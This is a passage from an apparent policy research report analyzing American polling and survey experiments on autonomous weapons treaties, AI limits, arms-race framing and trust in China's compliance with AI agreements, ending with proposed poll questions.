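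Almost everyone picked a side in the final question, so the 74 percent includes people with weak opinions. On the 0 to 10 scale, 66 percent rated the treaty above 5, the point the program labels "just tolerable". At least 8 percent of respondents therefore favored a treaty they considered no better than tolerable.

### Why support for the weapons treaty fell

Support for the treaty fell by 7 points between the two rounds, more than chance would normally produce. A change in the sample may explain part of the decline. In 2024 the program surveyed 3,610 registered voters, about two-thirds of whom answered the weapons questions. In 2025 it surveyed 1,202 adults, registered or not, from different opt-in panels. The second group seems to have followed the subject less closely. Nine percent had heard nothing about recent developments in AI, compared with 4 percent in 2024, even though AI had become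 far more prominent.

A change in the sample should have affected other proposals too, but support for domestic rules barely moved. Between the rounds, support for government tests of AI programs that make important decisions went from 81 to 79 percent, and support for audits of such programs went from 77 to 78 percent. So opinion on weapons may really have shifted, although the cause is unclear from the surveys.

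The argument about rivals is not an obvious cause. The share who found it convincing rose by 6 points, but respondents in 2025 were apparently more receptive to objections in general. Counterarguments to the domestic rules also gained. For example, the share convinced that government should intervene only after clear evidence of a problem rose from 51 to 60 percent.

A newer poll shows no sign that the public has since come to favor these weapons. *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports on a Morning Consult survey of 2,200 adults that the group sponsored in March 2026. Anthropic was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the dispute may have increased support for limits.

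### Comparing the two designs

America's New Majority Project measured a change of opinion but presented only one side. The Maryland program presented both sides, but it could not measure a change because it did not ask about the treaty beforehand. It found 74 percent support after respondents read brief arguments for and against the treaty, and support before that might have been 85 percent or 65 percent. The argument about rivals could have lowered support considerably and still left a majority in favor.

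The two surveys differed in the kind of restraint they proposed as well as in whether people heard a reply to the warning about a rival, so they can't establish that a reply makes the warning less persuasive. Voters in the 2024 poll were choosing policies for Americans alone, whereas a treaty would bind every country that signed it, so a rival could gain an advantage only by staying out or cheating. People who accept the warning about China therefore have less reason to reject a treaty than to reject limits that apply only to Americans.

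Gallup's results on weapons fit this explanation. In a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Gallup asked whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39 percent were in favor and 48 percent were opposed. When the question added that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53 percent were in favor and 32 percent were opposed. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that strong support rose 13 points, to 25 percent, and that the survey covered 3,128 adults from April 25 to May 5, 2025. The Axios headline names China, but Gallup's own account refers only to other nations.

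In the Gallup poll, opposition to the weapons went from a 9-point lead to a 21-point deficit. That 30-point shift is as large as the one in the America's New Majority Project poll, where limits stayed ahead because they had started with a much larger lead. The polls differ in that Gallup asked about a new situation, while America's New Majority Project repeated its question unchanged. But in both, restraint lost a lot of support when respondents considered a rival that did not hold back.

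Gallup's finding is compatible with majority support for a treaty. If both surveys are accurate, at least 27 percent of adults favor a treaty banning autonomous weapons but would want the United States to build them if other nations did so first.

### From weapons to AI development

The weapons treaty is in one respect a hard test of public support for limits on AI, because an enemy could use autonomous weapons against American soldiers, while better chatbots would pose a less direct threat. If most people accept the risk of a rival gaining an advantage in weapons, they might accept it more easily for other kinds of AI.

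But the treaty also draws support that limits on AI in general would not, because many people object to letting a machine decide whom to kill. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines how far that objection extends. For the study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, including 1,000 in the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention.

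The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country. People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle viewed that system less favorably, but Jungherr and colleagues found no broad link between this objection and support for military AI as a whole. If the objection does not extend from autonomous killing to choosing targets for air strikes, it is unlikely to create much support for limits on civilian AI.

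The study also found that people who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some people regard military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, fear of AI could increase the desire to keep up with rivals, and not everyone who worries about AI would support restraint.

People also oppose autonomous weapons out of concern for civilians, a reason with no close equivalent in a debate about more powerful AI. Both of the Maryland program's arguments for the treaty relied on this concern. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in which information about targeting risks affected support in similar ways in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant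 difference. The experiment did not vary whether the enemy had autonomous weapons, so it does not contradict Gallup's result.

The ban would also leave most AI development untouched. A pause would delay medical and commercial uses as well as military ones, so its opponents would have other arguments besides the risk that a rival might gain an advantage.

In its 2024 survey, the Maryland program also asked about a treaty on "large-scale AI programs". Member countries would agree on rules to ensure that humans can always shut these systems down, that the systems are secure against hacking and misuse, and that they do not cause major unintended harm. An international agency would inspect large AI projects. The briefing mentioned that some experts fear AI could escape human control and that others consider this unrealistic. Seventy-seven percent favored the treaty and 23 percent opposed it, almost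 the same result as for the weapons treaty that year.

Respondents read an argument that letting the agency inspect private companies would violate national sovereignty. Fifty-eight percent found it convincing, but most respondents still favored the treaty. In Fathom's 2026 survey, by contrast, 34 percent supported international cooperation if the United States had to cede control. The Maryland respondents had read what the agency would do and why, which may have made the loss of control seem more acceptable. They also had to choose between favoring and opposing the treaty.

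This is better evidence about AI development than the vote on weapons, but it does not test the argument about China. The program had told respondents that a country outside the treaty could pull ahead in weapons, but it gave no such warning about AI development. The rules also concerned safety and did not cap how powerful AI could become, so someone could favor inspections and shutdown switches while expecting American companies to develop AI as fast as before.

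## Randomized experiments on arms races and other countries' behavior

In a 2018 randomized experiment, reading about the dangers of an AI arms race made Americans slightly less willing to invest in military AI, while reading an argument for staying ahead of China had little effect. Newer experiments have varied who writes an AI agreement, how many countries join it and who enforces it. None appears to have varied whether China joins or complies, so the closest evidence comes from research on climate policy and autonomous weapons.

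### What random assignment adds

America's New Majority Project had no comparison group for its 16-point shift. In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly choose which respondents read the warning about China, so the groups being compared are alike on average, even in traits nobody measured.

Horowitz (2016) points out in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that any slant in the rest of the questionnaire affects every group equally, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

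Random assignment does not make a sample representative or show which sentence in a text changed people's minds. An experiment also measures a text's effect only relative to what the comparison group read. If both groups have heard about China, the experiment cannot show how hearing about China affects their answers.

### The 2018 experiment on a US-China arms race

The main American experiment on AI and China is more than eight years old. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports it. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who ran the study, worked with the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University. YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults from June 6 to 14, 2018, and selected 2,000 who together resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick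 out favorable results afterward.

All respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars. The survey then randomly split them into four groups, and GovAI's *Appendix B* gives the text for each. The control group read nothing more. The "nationalism" group read that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It also read a quotation from a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.

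The "war risks" group read that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, and that this could cause catastrophic accidents involving nuclear weapons. The text ended with Elon Musk's warning that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The "common humanity" group read the same warning about accidents, followed by a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but that with proper management researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

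Respondents then rated two statements, shown in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could include laboratories working together or common safety standards.

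| Text | People | Invest in military AI: agree | Disagree | Lead | Cooperate with China: agree | Disagree | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49% | 14% | +36 | 49% | 16% | +33 |
| Nationalism | 505 | 48% | 17% | +31 | 46% | 19% | +27 |
| War risks | 493 | 46% | 20% | +26 | 50% | 16% | +35 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | +37 | 51% | 15% | +36 |

The leads in the table use unrounded percentages. The remaining respondents were neutral or did not know.

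GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on the experiment, reports that the war-risks text decreased agreement with military investment by 27 percent, which is easy to misread as 27 percentage points. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from 2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree" and assigned the overall average to people who said they did not know. By this method, the published percentages imply an average score of about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 in the war-risks group, which is 27 percent lower. In percentage points, agreement fell by 3 and disagreement rose by 6. The report's summary describes the effect as a slight decrease.

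Even this small effect is uncertain. Three texts and two statements make six comparisons with the control group, and only one of them showed a clear difference. If none of the texts had any effect and the six tests were independent, the chance that at least one would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

A common correction for running multiple tests is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that the war-risks effect would narrowly miss this stricter threshold.

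The common-humanity group read the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents but supported military investment as much as the control group did, which is another reason for caution. If the war-risks effect is real, it probably came from Musk's quotation, in which he blamed the competition itself for the danger. In his quotation, Hawking blamed poor management of the technology, and someone who agrees with him has less reason to oppose military investment.

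The nationalism text had no clear effect on either statement. Given the size of the groups, it is unlikely to have increased support for military investment by more than about 5 points. By comparison, support for the fastest possible development rose by 14 points in America's New Majority Project's polling. But Zhang and Dafoe's control group had also read about an arms race with China, and the statement about military investment mentioned falling behind. The experiment therefore shows that a longer version of the argument added little for people who had already seen a short one, but not how people respond when a pollster first brings up China.

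Support for cooperation was 3 points lower in the nationalism group than in the control group, but the true effect could be anything from a 9-point drop to a 4-point rise.

### Wanting both an arms buildup and cooperation

People's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, even though the statements sound like opposites. The correlation was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that the more someone favored one policy, the more they opposed the other. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, which pushes the correlation up, so people may see more conflict between the policies than this figure suggests.

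According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation was −0.12 in the war-risks group and −0.06 in the control group. Zhang and Dafoe say that people who read about the risks were more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive. But with about 500 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.06.

Their chapter also reports that 29 percent of those who favored cooperation favored more military investment, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Across the four groups, 49 percent favored cooperation and 48 percent favored military investment. If only 29 percent of cooperation's supporters wanted more investment, about 67 percent of everyone else must have wanted it, and the correlation between the two views would be strongly negative. The 29 percent is more likely to be a share of all respondents, in which case about six in ten supporters of cooperation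 also wanted more military investment.

Many Americans therefore seem to have wanted to prepare for a race while trying to negotiate a way out of it. The United States did much the same during the Cold War, when it built nuclear weapons while negotiating limits on them with the Soviet Union. So support for military AI doesn't reliably predict opposition to an agreement with China.

In the control group, three times as many people agreed as disagreed with the statement about cooperation, even though it named China and mentioned a drawback. But they may have had only joint research in mind, and nobody asked them about slowing AI development.

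These answers are a baseline from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few people had used a capable AI system. Americans also did not see their country as the clear leader at the time. In a separate part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe randomly asked half the sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate Chinese research. Forty-six percent rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 53 percent rated Chinese research that highly. A warning about falling behind may work differently on people who believe their country is ahead.

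### Experiments on AI rules and agreements

Researchers have since studied AI rules with conjoint experiments, which vary several features of a policy at once. Each respondent chooses between two proposals with randomly assigned features. Researchers then calculate how often people choose proposals with a given feature. If the feature makes no difference, people choose those proposals about half the time.

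The nearest thing to a randomized study of an AI treaty is described by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, a set of presentation slides. The three researchers surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. They varied four features of an international agreement:

- the number of participating countries, which was 40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195
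- who led the writing of the proposal: the United Nations, the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil together
- enforcement, which was global, multilateral, domestic or absent
- the focus, such as user data, job losses, autonomous weapons or risks in general

Across the six countries, people most strongly preferred agreements with many members. They also liked United Nations leadership and some forms of enforcement. The slides plot the effects without printing their values, but the chart's narrow range suggests that no single feature had a large effect on choices.

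The preference for broad participation fits the idea that people are more willing to accept limits when others accept them too. But respondents did not learn which countries had joined, and an agreement among 160 countries could still leave out China. The "China leads" version does not show whether Americans wanted China to take part, because someone who rejected it might have been happy for China to join an agreement that another party wrote. Gallego and colleagues also made people choose between two agreements, so the results show which one people preferred but not whether they wanted either.

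Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a simpler design in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Their proposals varied in whether they aimed for innovation or safety, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents considered AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading about the benefits and risks of each use.

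Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features. Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest.

Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, however. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while those in the other five countries preferred international ones. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international rules because of their countries' competitive position. That is plausible and would fit the near-even split Fox News found on coordinating regulations. But the researchers randomized the features of the proposals and could not randomize nationality, so the experiment does not show that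 rivalry causes the American indifference, or that Americans would prefer international rules if China accepted them.

### Climate policy when other countries do not act

Climate policy offers indirect evidence, because researchers have asked Americans whether their country should act if others do not. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) collects such surveys. In nine polls between 2002 and 2013, Americans chose whether the United States should reduce greenhouse gas emissions regardless of what other countries did, only if certain other countries did too, or not at all.

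| Should the United States reduce its emissions? | Average share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|
| Yes, regardless of what other countries do | 80% |
| Only if other industrialized countries do | 4% |
| Only if industrialized and developing countries, such as China and India, do | 9% |
| No | 7% |

On these figures, 80 percent supported unilateral cuts, and 93 percent would have supported cuts if every major country made them. Asking the same kind of question about AI would distinguish people who support unilateral restraint from those who support only mutual restraint.

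Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz also surveyed 708 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person said what the United States should do in five situations, from a large increase in other countries' fossil fuel use to a large decrease. The survey was not a randomized experiment, though people sometimes take it for one. Everyone answered all five questions, so it has the same weaknesses as a before-and-after question.

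Tingley and Tomz scored answers from −100, for a large increase in American fossil fuel use, to 100, for a large decrease. The average was 53 when other countries kept their use at current levels, 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones. It did not fall when other countries increased their use, so Americans on average still favored cutting their own.

The average partly hides differences among respondents. Fifty-five percent gave the same answer in every situation, and 23 percent consistently wanted to do more when other countries did more and less when other countries did less. Another 5 percent wanted the reverse, often to compensate for other countries' pollution. The sample leaned heavily Democratic, but the share who always gave the same answer was similar in both parties.

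There are good reasons to doubt that opinion on AI works the same way, with an agreement with China adding supporters and Chinese refusal driving few away. People probably care more about what other countries do when falling behind could threaten their security. A country that cuts emissions alone pays higher energy prices but still gets cleaner air, while a country that stops developing AI alone might leave a rival with better weapons.

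Another country's promises may also affect support. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries. They found that a government's unconditional pledge to cut emissions increased support for ambitious policy in other countries, but a pledge to act if others acted did not. By analogy, a Chinese offer to slow AI development if the United States did the same might win over fewer Americans than a Chinese slowdown already under way. But negotiations are more likely to begin with a conditional offer, and nobody has tested either approach with AI.

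Tingley and Tomz did find strong support for imposing economic sanctions on polluting countries or shaming them in international forums, especially if those countries were violating a treaty. So if China broke an AI agreement, Americans might want to punish it in other areas before giving up their own limits.

### Weapons that rivals already have

Autonomous weapons are closer to the argument about China, because a rival's weapons are a direct threat. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, found that people who read descriptions that made these weapons seem necessary supported them more than people who read no description. He used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), but those who read no description opposed the weapons on balance, as people did in an earlier survey by another researcher.

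One reason people see autonomous weapons as necessary seems to be that rivals have them. In The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that moral qualms about the weapons go away once adversaries are developing and deploying them. Gallup likewise found that a majority favored building such weapons if other nations had built them first.

Critics objected that Horowitz gave people only reasons to favor the weapons. He replied that the public already opposed them and he wanted to see whether anything could weaken that opposition, so he left out a description in which the weapons were clearly worse than the alternatives. This is a reasonable way to test how firm opinion is, but it shows how far support can rise when people hear only one side. Support may rise less in a debate.

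Research outside the United States points in a similar direction. In the doctoral thesis *Public Opinion and National Security*, which includes a survey experiment on Taiwan's semiconductor industry, Singer (2024) concludes that people become more willing to bear economic costs when an adversary competes with their country in technology. If Americans react the same way, a Chinese advance could increase support for spending on the AI race. But Taiwan faces a threat of invasion, so its people have more reason than Americans to see a technological lead as protection.

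### The untested effect of China's choices

The experiments give fairly good reason to think that a rival's weapons make Americans more willing to build their own. They do not show that mentioning China lowers support for a pause in AI development, because none tested the same pause question with and without mentioning China. The closest evidence is still the uncontrolled shift that America's New Majority Project recorded, which concerned "limits" in general rather than a pause.

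The effect of a Chinese commitment is even less certain. It could be large if opponents of a pause mainly fear that China would continue developing AI, or small if most of them do not believe China would keep its word.

A fairly simple experiment could measure both effects. One group would answer a question about an American pause with no mention of China. Three others would answer the same question after reading that China had refused to pause, that it had agreed to pause under inspection, or that it had agreed but inspectors suspected it of cheating. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each, or 6,400 in all. With groups of about 500, Zhang and Dafoe had that chance only for differences of about 9 points or more.

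## Whether Americans expect China to keep an agreement

In a May 2024 poll, 74 percent of American voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. But at least 27 percent of voters both distrusted the party and wanted limits on American AI development. No pollster appears to have asked Americans about an AI treaty that names China and includes inspections, or about what the United States should do if China cheated.

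### How far Americans trust China to comply

The 74 percent figure comes from the America's New Majority Project poll in which support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent. The pollsters asked how much voters trusted the Chinese Communist Party "to comply with potential international agreements" limiting AI. Four percent trusted it a great deal, 14 percent trusted it somewhat and 9 percent did not know.

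The question's wording may have increased distrust. It named the ruling party instead of the country, and it offered no answer between "somewhat" and "no trust", so voters with a little trust had to choose one or the other. It also did not mention inspections, which might reassure voters who would never rely on a rival government's promise alone.

Even so, neither the wording nor the sponsor can explain most of the distrust. Pew Research Center (2025) asked about "China" instead of the party and found almost the same level of distrust, 76 percent. Pew asked about regulation, not about keeping promises, so the similar results suggest that both polls measured a general attitude toward China. Few Americans know much about the country's record on arms control. YouGov found in May 2026 that only 63 percent knew that China has nuclear weapons.

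Distrust varied greatly by age in the America's New Majority Project poll.

| Voters | Great deal of trust or some | No trust | Don't know | Change in support for limits after the China question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 49% | 30% | 20% | −2 points |
| Millennials | 23% | 65% | 12% | −10 points |
| Gen X | 12% | 83% | 5% | −19 points |
| Baby boomers and older | 6% | 89% | 5% | −21 points |

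The more a generation distrusted the party, the more its support for limits fell. Some older voters may have first assumed that China would share the limits, which would help explain this pattern. But older voters' support was also higher to begin with, so it had more room to fall. Gen Z's answers to the trust question were not far from the roughly 25 percent for each of the four options that random clicking would produce. The youngest and oldest generations also ended up with about the same support for limits, despite a 59-point gap in distrust.

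The trust question is now more than two years old, and attitudes toward China have softened since. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found in July 2025 that a majority of Americans favored cooperation and engagement with China. But they remain wary. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll of 1,025 adults, 37 percent called China a rival, 21 percent an adversary and 2 percent an ally, and almost eight in ten thought China wanted to be the dominant world leader (Montanaro, 2026).

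Yet seven in ten respondents in that poll wanted the United States to lower tariffs on China in exchange for larger Chinese purchases of American farm products. Americans are evidently willing to bargain with a government whose aims they distrust. But a trade deal is easier to enforce than an AI agreement. If China stops buying crops, American officials will see it in the trade figures and can restore the tariffs, whereas they might not notice a secret AI project until China had already pulled ahead.

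### Where cooperation seemed possible

In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked about cooperation instead of compliance. Each respondent estimated the likelihood that the United States and China could cooperate on each of three AI problems, chosen at random from a list of five. According to GovAI, the average estimate was highest, at 48 percent, for aligning AI with human values and lowest, at 40 percent, for preventing AI-assisted surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. Zhang and Dafoe found the low figure for surveillance unsurprising because the two governments take different positions on human rights.

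Alignment is much closer than the other problem to the subject of a treaty on smarter-than-human AI, so its higher rating is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a treaty. But the ratings differed by only 8 points, and an average of 48 percent could mean that most people thought the odds were about even, or that half were confident and half dismissive. People could also expect the two countries to cooperate without expecting China to keep an agreement, because countries can write a safety standard together that one of them later breaks.

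In a survey that the Annenberg Public Policy Center ran in February and March 2026, only 5 percent of Americans expected AI to improve relations between the United States and China, according to ScienceBlog. That is a prediction about AI's overall effect, and someone who expects AI to worsen the rivalry may see more need for an agreement.

### Four possible outcomes

Whether distrust matters depends on which outcomes a person would accept. If each country either restrains its AI development or does not, there are four:

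| | China restrains | China does not restrain |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States restrains** | Both restrain | Only the United States restrains |
| **The United States does not restrain** | Only China restrains | Neither restrains |

A treaty is meant to get both countries to restrain AI development. If China cheats, the United States restrains its development alone, at least until it discovers the violation. Without a treaty or an American law, neither country is likely to restrain its development.

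Some people prefer American restraint to an unlimited AI race even if China keeps going, so the risk that China would cheat gives them little reason to oppose a treaty. Others would not limit American AI even if China limited its own, so they would reject a treaty however much they trusted China. Distrust of China can change the minds only of people who want both countries to limit AI but would rather race than have the United States limit AI alone.

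The effect of distrust on support for a treaty depends on which voters are distrustful. In the earlier example of 100 voters, 40 would pause AI whatever China did and 30 only if China paused too. Suppose 74 of the 100 are certain that China would cheat. If they include all 30 voters whose support depends on China, support for a treaty falls from 70 to 40. If they include only 4 of those 30, the fewest possible, support falls to 66.

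People are rarely certain, so the chance they give to Chinese compliance also matters. Let *b* be the benefit a voter sees in both countries restraining, and *l* the loss she sees in the United States restraining alone, each compared with neither restraining. If she thinks China would comply with probability *p*, a treaty is worthwhile for her when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, or *p* > *l* / (*b* + *l*).

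If the loss is three times as large as the benefit, she needs to believe that China is more than 75 percent likely to comply. Inspections that would catch nine in ten violations early enough for the United States to resume development without losing ground would cut the expected loss from cheating by 90 percent and lower the threshold to about 23 percent. A voter who puts the chance of compliance at 30 percent would oppose a treaty without inspections and support the same treaty with them.

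Distrust of China could still lead some people to oppose a treaty even if they want the United States to restrain AI development whatever China does. They might fear that a broken treaty would discredit restraint at home, or prefer to put the political effort into a domestic law.

### Distrusting China and wanting limits anyway

In the America's New Majority Project poll, 50 percent of voters wanted American limits after considering the prospect of China leading in AI. If 74 percent had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party, only 26 percent gave another answer. Even if all of that 26 percent wanted limits, the other 24 percent who wanted them had no trust in the party. So at least nearly half of the voters who wanted limits also distrusted the party.

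This calculation assumes that both percentages are shares of the same group of respondents. That is probably true, because the project describes a single sample and does not mention that only some respondents were asked either question.

The age breakdown raises the minimum. Seventy percent of Gen Z did not express distrust, but only 53 percent of that generation wanted limits, so the 26 percent cannot all have wanted limits. Repeating the calculation within each generation gives a minimum of 41 percent for baby boomers and older voters, 29 percent for Gen X, 15 percent for millennials and zero for Gen Z. The project's published age groups imply that these generations made up about 43, 25, 17 and 15 percent of the sample. The combined minimum is then

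0.43 × 41 + 0.25 × 29 + 0.17 × 15 + 0.15 × 0 ≈ 27 percent.

More than half of those who wanted limits therefore had no trust in the party to keep an agreement. The true share is probably higher, because the minimum applies only if as few distrustful voters as possible wanted limits. If distrust and support for limits were unrelated within each generation, about 37 percent of all voters would have held both views.

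These voters seem to accept some American restraint, though not necessarily a pause, without counting on China. As many as 47 percent of voters may have distrusted the party without choosing limits. They could include people who would support limits if China were bound too, others who oppose limits in any case, and some who are undecided. The poll cannot separate these groups. A treaty with convincing inspections might win over the first group but would do little to persuade committed opponents.

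Another survey suggests that many voters distrust China but still support inspections. In February 2024, 77 percent of registered voters favored an agency to inspect large AI projects, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence Favored by Very Large* (2024). If this survey and the May 2024 poll were both accurate, at least 51 percent of registered voters favored the agency and had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits. The agency question did not specify whether China would take part, so some of these voters may have pictured an agency without China.

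### Inspections, cheating and acting first

The closest thing to a poll about a treaty with China is still Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, in which about half of respondents supported a statement on cooperation. The statement did not mention inspections or limits on how powerful AI could become.

The clearest mention of inspections is in the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 question on the autonomous weapons treaty. Seventy-seven percent of adults under 35 favored the treaty, as did 73 percent of those 65 and over. Support was lowest among people aged 55 to 64, at 62 percent. The gap between the youngest and oldest generations in distrust of the Chinese Communist Party is much larger, at 59 points. Older Americans therefore seem willing to support a treaty with inspections despite their distrust, although the question did not name China. The program did not test a version without inspections,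 so nobody knows how much support they added.

These surveys came closest to addressing cheating in the program's argument that violators of the treaty would gain an advantage. But the program did not ask what the United States should do after catching a violator. A treaty could lose its majority support at the first credible accusation, or it could survive if most people wanted to pressure China before leaving.

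There is more polling on whether the United States should restrain its AI development alone. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). Five months earlier, a majority of voters in the Change Research poll that Swartz analyzed preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Slowing down is a larger step than adopting stricter rules, which may explain why it divided people more.

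The United States could act first without committing to act alone, by stopping for six months, inviting China to do the same and resuming if China refused. That would set the country back much less than an open-ended American pause, and some people who refuse to fall behind might accept it. None of these polls included that option.

### Questions that would separate the groups

To count how many people's support depends on China, a pollster has to ask each person about more than one outcome. Two questions would be enough for a first estimate. The pollster should put them in random order and accept "not sure" as an answer:

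1. "Suppose China stops building AI systems more powerful than today's, and inspectors confirm this. Should the United States stop too, or keep building them?"
2. "Suppose China keeps building AI systems more powerful than today's. Should the United States stop anyway, or keep building them?"

| If China stops | If China keeps building | What the answers would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | The person supports unilateral restraint, so distrust of China should matter little. |
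| Stop | Keep building | The person supports only mutual restraint, so expectations about Chinese compliance could decide the matter. |
| Keep building | Keep building | The person opposes restraint, and even a treaty that China kept would not help. |
| Keep building | Stop | The person may have misread a question, or may think the United States can develop AI safely only without a rival. |

The first row measures support for an American pause regardless of what China does, and the first two rows together measure support for a pause that both countries keep. If only 5 percent of voters were in the second row, the argument about China would have little effect on public opinion. If 40 percent were, the success of a treaty could depend on whether voters believed China would comply.

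Two further questions would test whether inspections help. Half the sample, chosen at random, would read that international inspectors could visit large data centers in both countries at short notice. The other half would read about the same agreement without inspections:

3. "If the United States and China agreed to stop building AI systems more powerful than today's, how likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that China would keep the agreement for five years?"
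4. "Would you support or oppose this agreement?"

If inspections raised both expected compliance and support, mainly among people who favor restraint only if it is mutual, distrust would be an obstacle that negotiators could reduce. If they raised expected compliance but not support, most opponents would have other objections, such as the loss of American control. If they raised support but not expected compliance, people would probably value the chance to catch China early even though they expected it to cheat. If neither changed, that would suggest that people doubt the inspections would work, or that a single sentence about them was too little to persuade people.

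The last two questions would cover cheating and acting first:

5. "Suppose inspectors found that China was breaking the agreement. Should the United States leave the agreement at once, give China a deadline to comply before leaving, or keep to its own limits regardless?"
6. "Should the United States stop building more powerful AI systems for six months, and then continue the pause only if China joins?"

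If most supporters would want the United States to leave the agreement as soon as it suspected a violation, a president would have little public backing for settling the dispute. If they preferred a deadline, negotiators would have time. The most informative answers to the sixth question would come from people who favor restraint only if it is mutual. If many of them accepted a six-month American pause, polls about falling behind would understate how willing the public is to let the United States pause first.

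The pollster should also ask which country is ahead, as Pew Research Center (2026) did in June. If both countries stopped, a voter who thinks the United States leads would expect it to stay ahead. A voter who thinks China leads would expect the United States to stay behind, so she might oppose the agreement even if she were sure that China would keep it.

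## Support for keeping the American lead and slowing China

About three-quarters of Americans think it at least somewhat important that the United States lead the world in AI, but fewer than half call it extremely or very important. In a 2026 Pew survey, only 12 percent thought the country was ahead of China. Restrictions that would slow only China are popular. In most polls since 2023, 58 to 73 percent have supported limits on selling or renting AI technology to China. Many who support these limits also want safety rules at home.

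### How much the lead matters

Vigers and Lall report that 79 percent of adults in Gallup's 2025 survey called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI technology than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28.

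Most of this 36-point gap probably comes from the answer scale. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22 percent chose "extremely important", 21 percent "very", 34 percent "somewhat", 13 percent "not too" and 9 percent "not at all". Adding the "somewhat" group brings Pew's figure to 77 percent, 2 points below Gallup's. Gallup's figure presumably also includes people who consider the issue only somewhat important, since Vigers and Lall do not distinguish degrees of importance.

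RAND asked people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent gave it a 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. (RAND's published table numbers the answers from 1 to 11, so its last row shows the people who gave a 10.) RAND called the results a "resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. That overstates the results, because the survey question didn't mention any trade-offs.

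American Compass (2026), from a conservative think tank that wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, reports a YouGov survey that let respondents reject the idea of a race. Of the 1,000 people surveyed from May 1 to 5, 2026, 32 percent called winning the AI race very important, 18 percent called it somewhat important, and 25 percent answered that AI is not a race and that everyone benefits from technological progress. (The summary gives 54 percent for the first two groups combined, but the chart and the text give 50.) Among people who accepted the premise and had a view, five in six thought winning was important. Some of Gallup's 79 percent might also have rejected the idea of a race if given that option.

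| Poll | Highest rating | Two highest ratings | Important to any degree, or above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | not reported | not reported | 79% |
| RAND, spring 2025 | 37% | 45% | 72% |
| American Compass, May 2026 | 32% | 50% | 50% |
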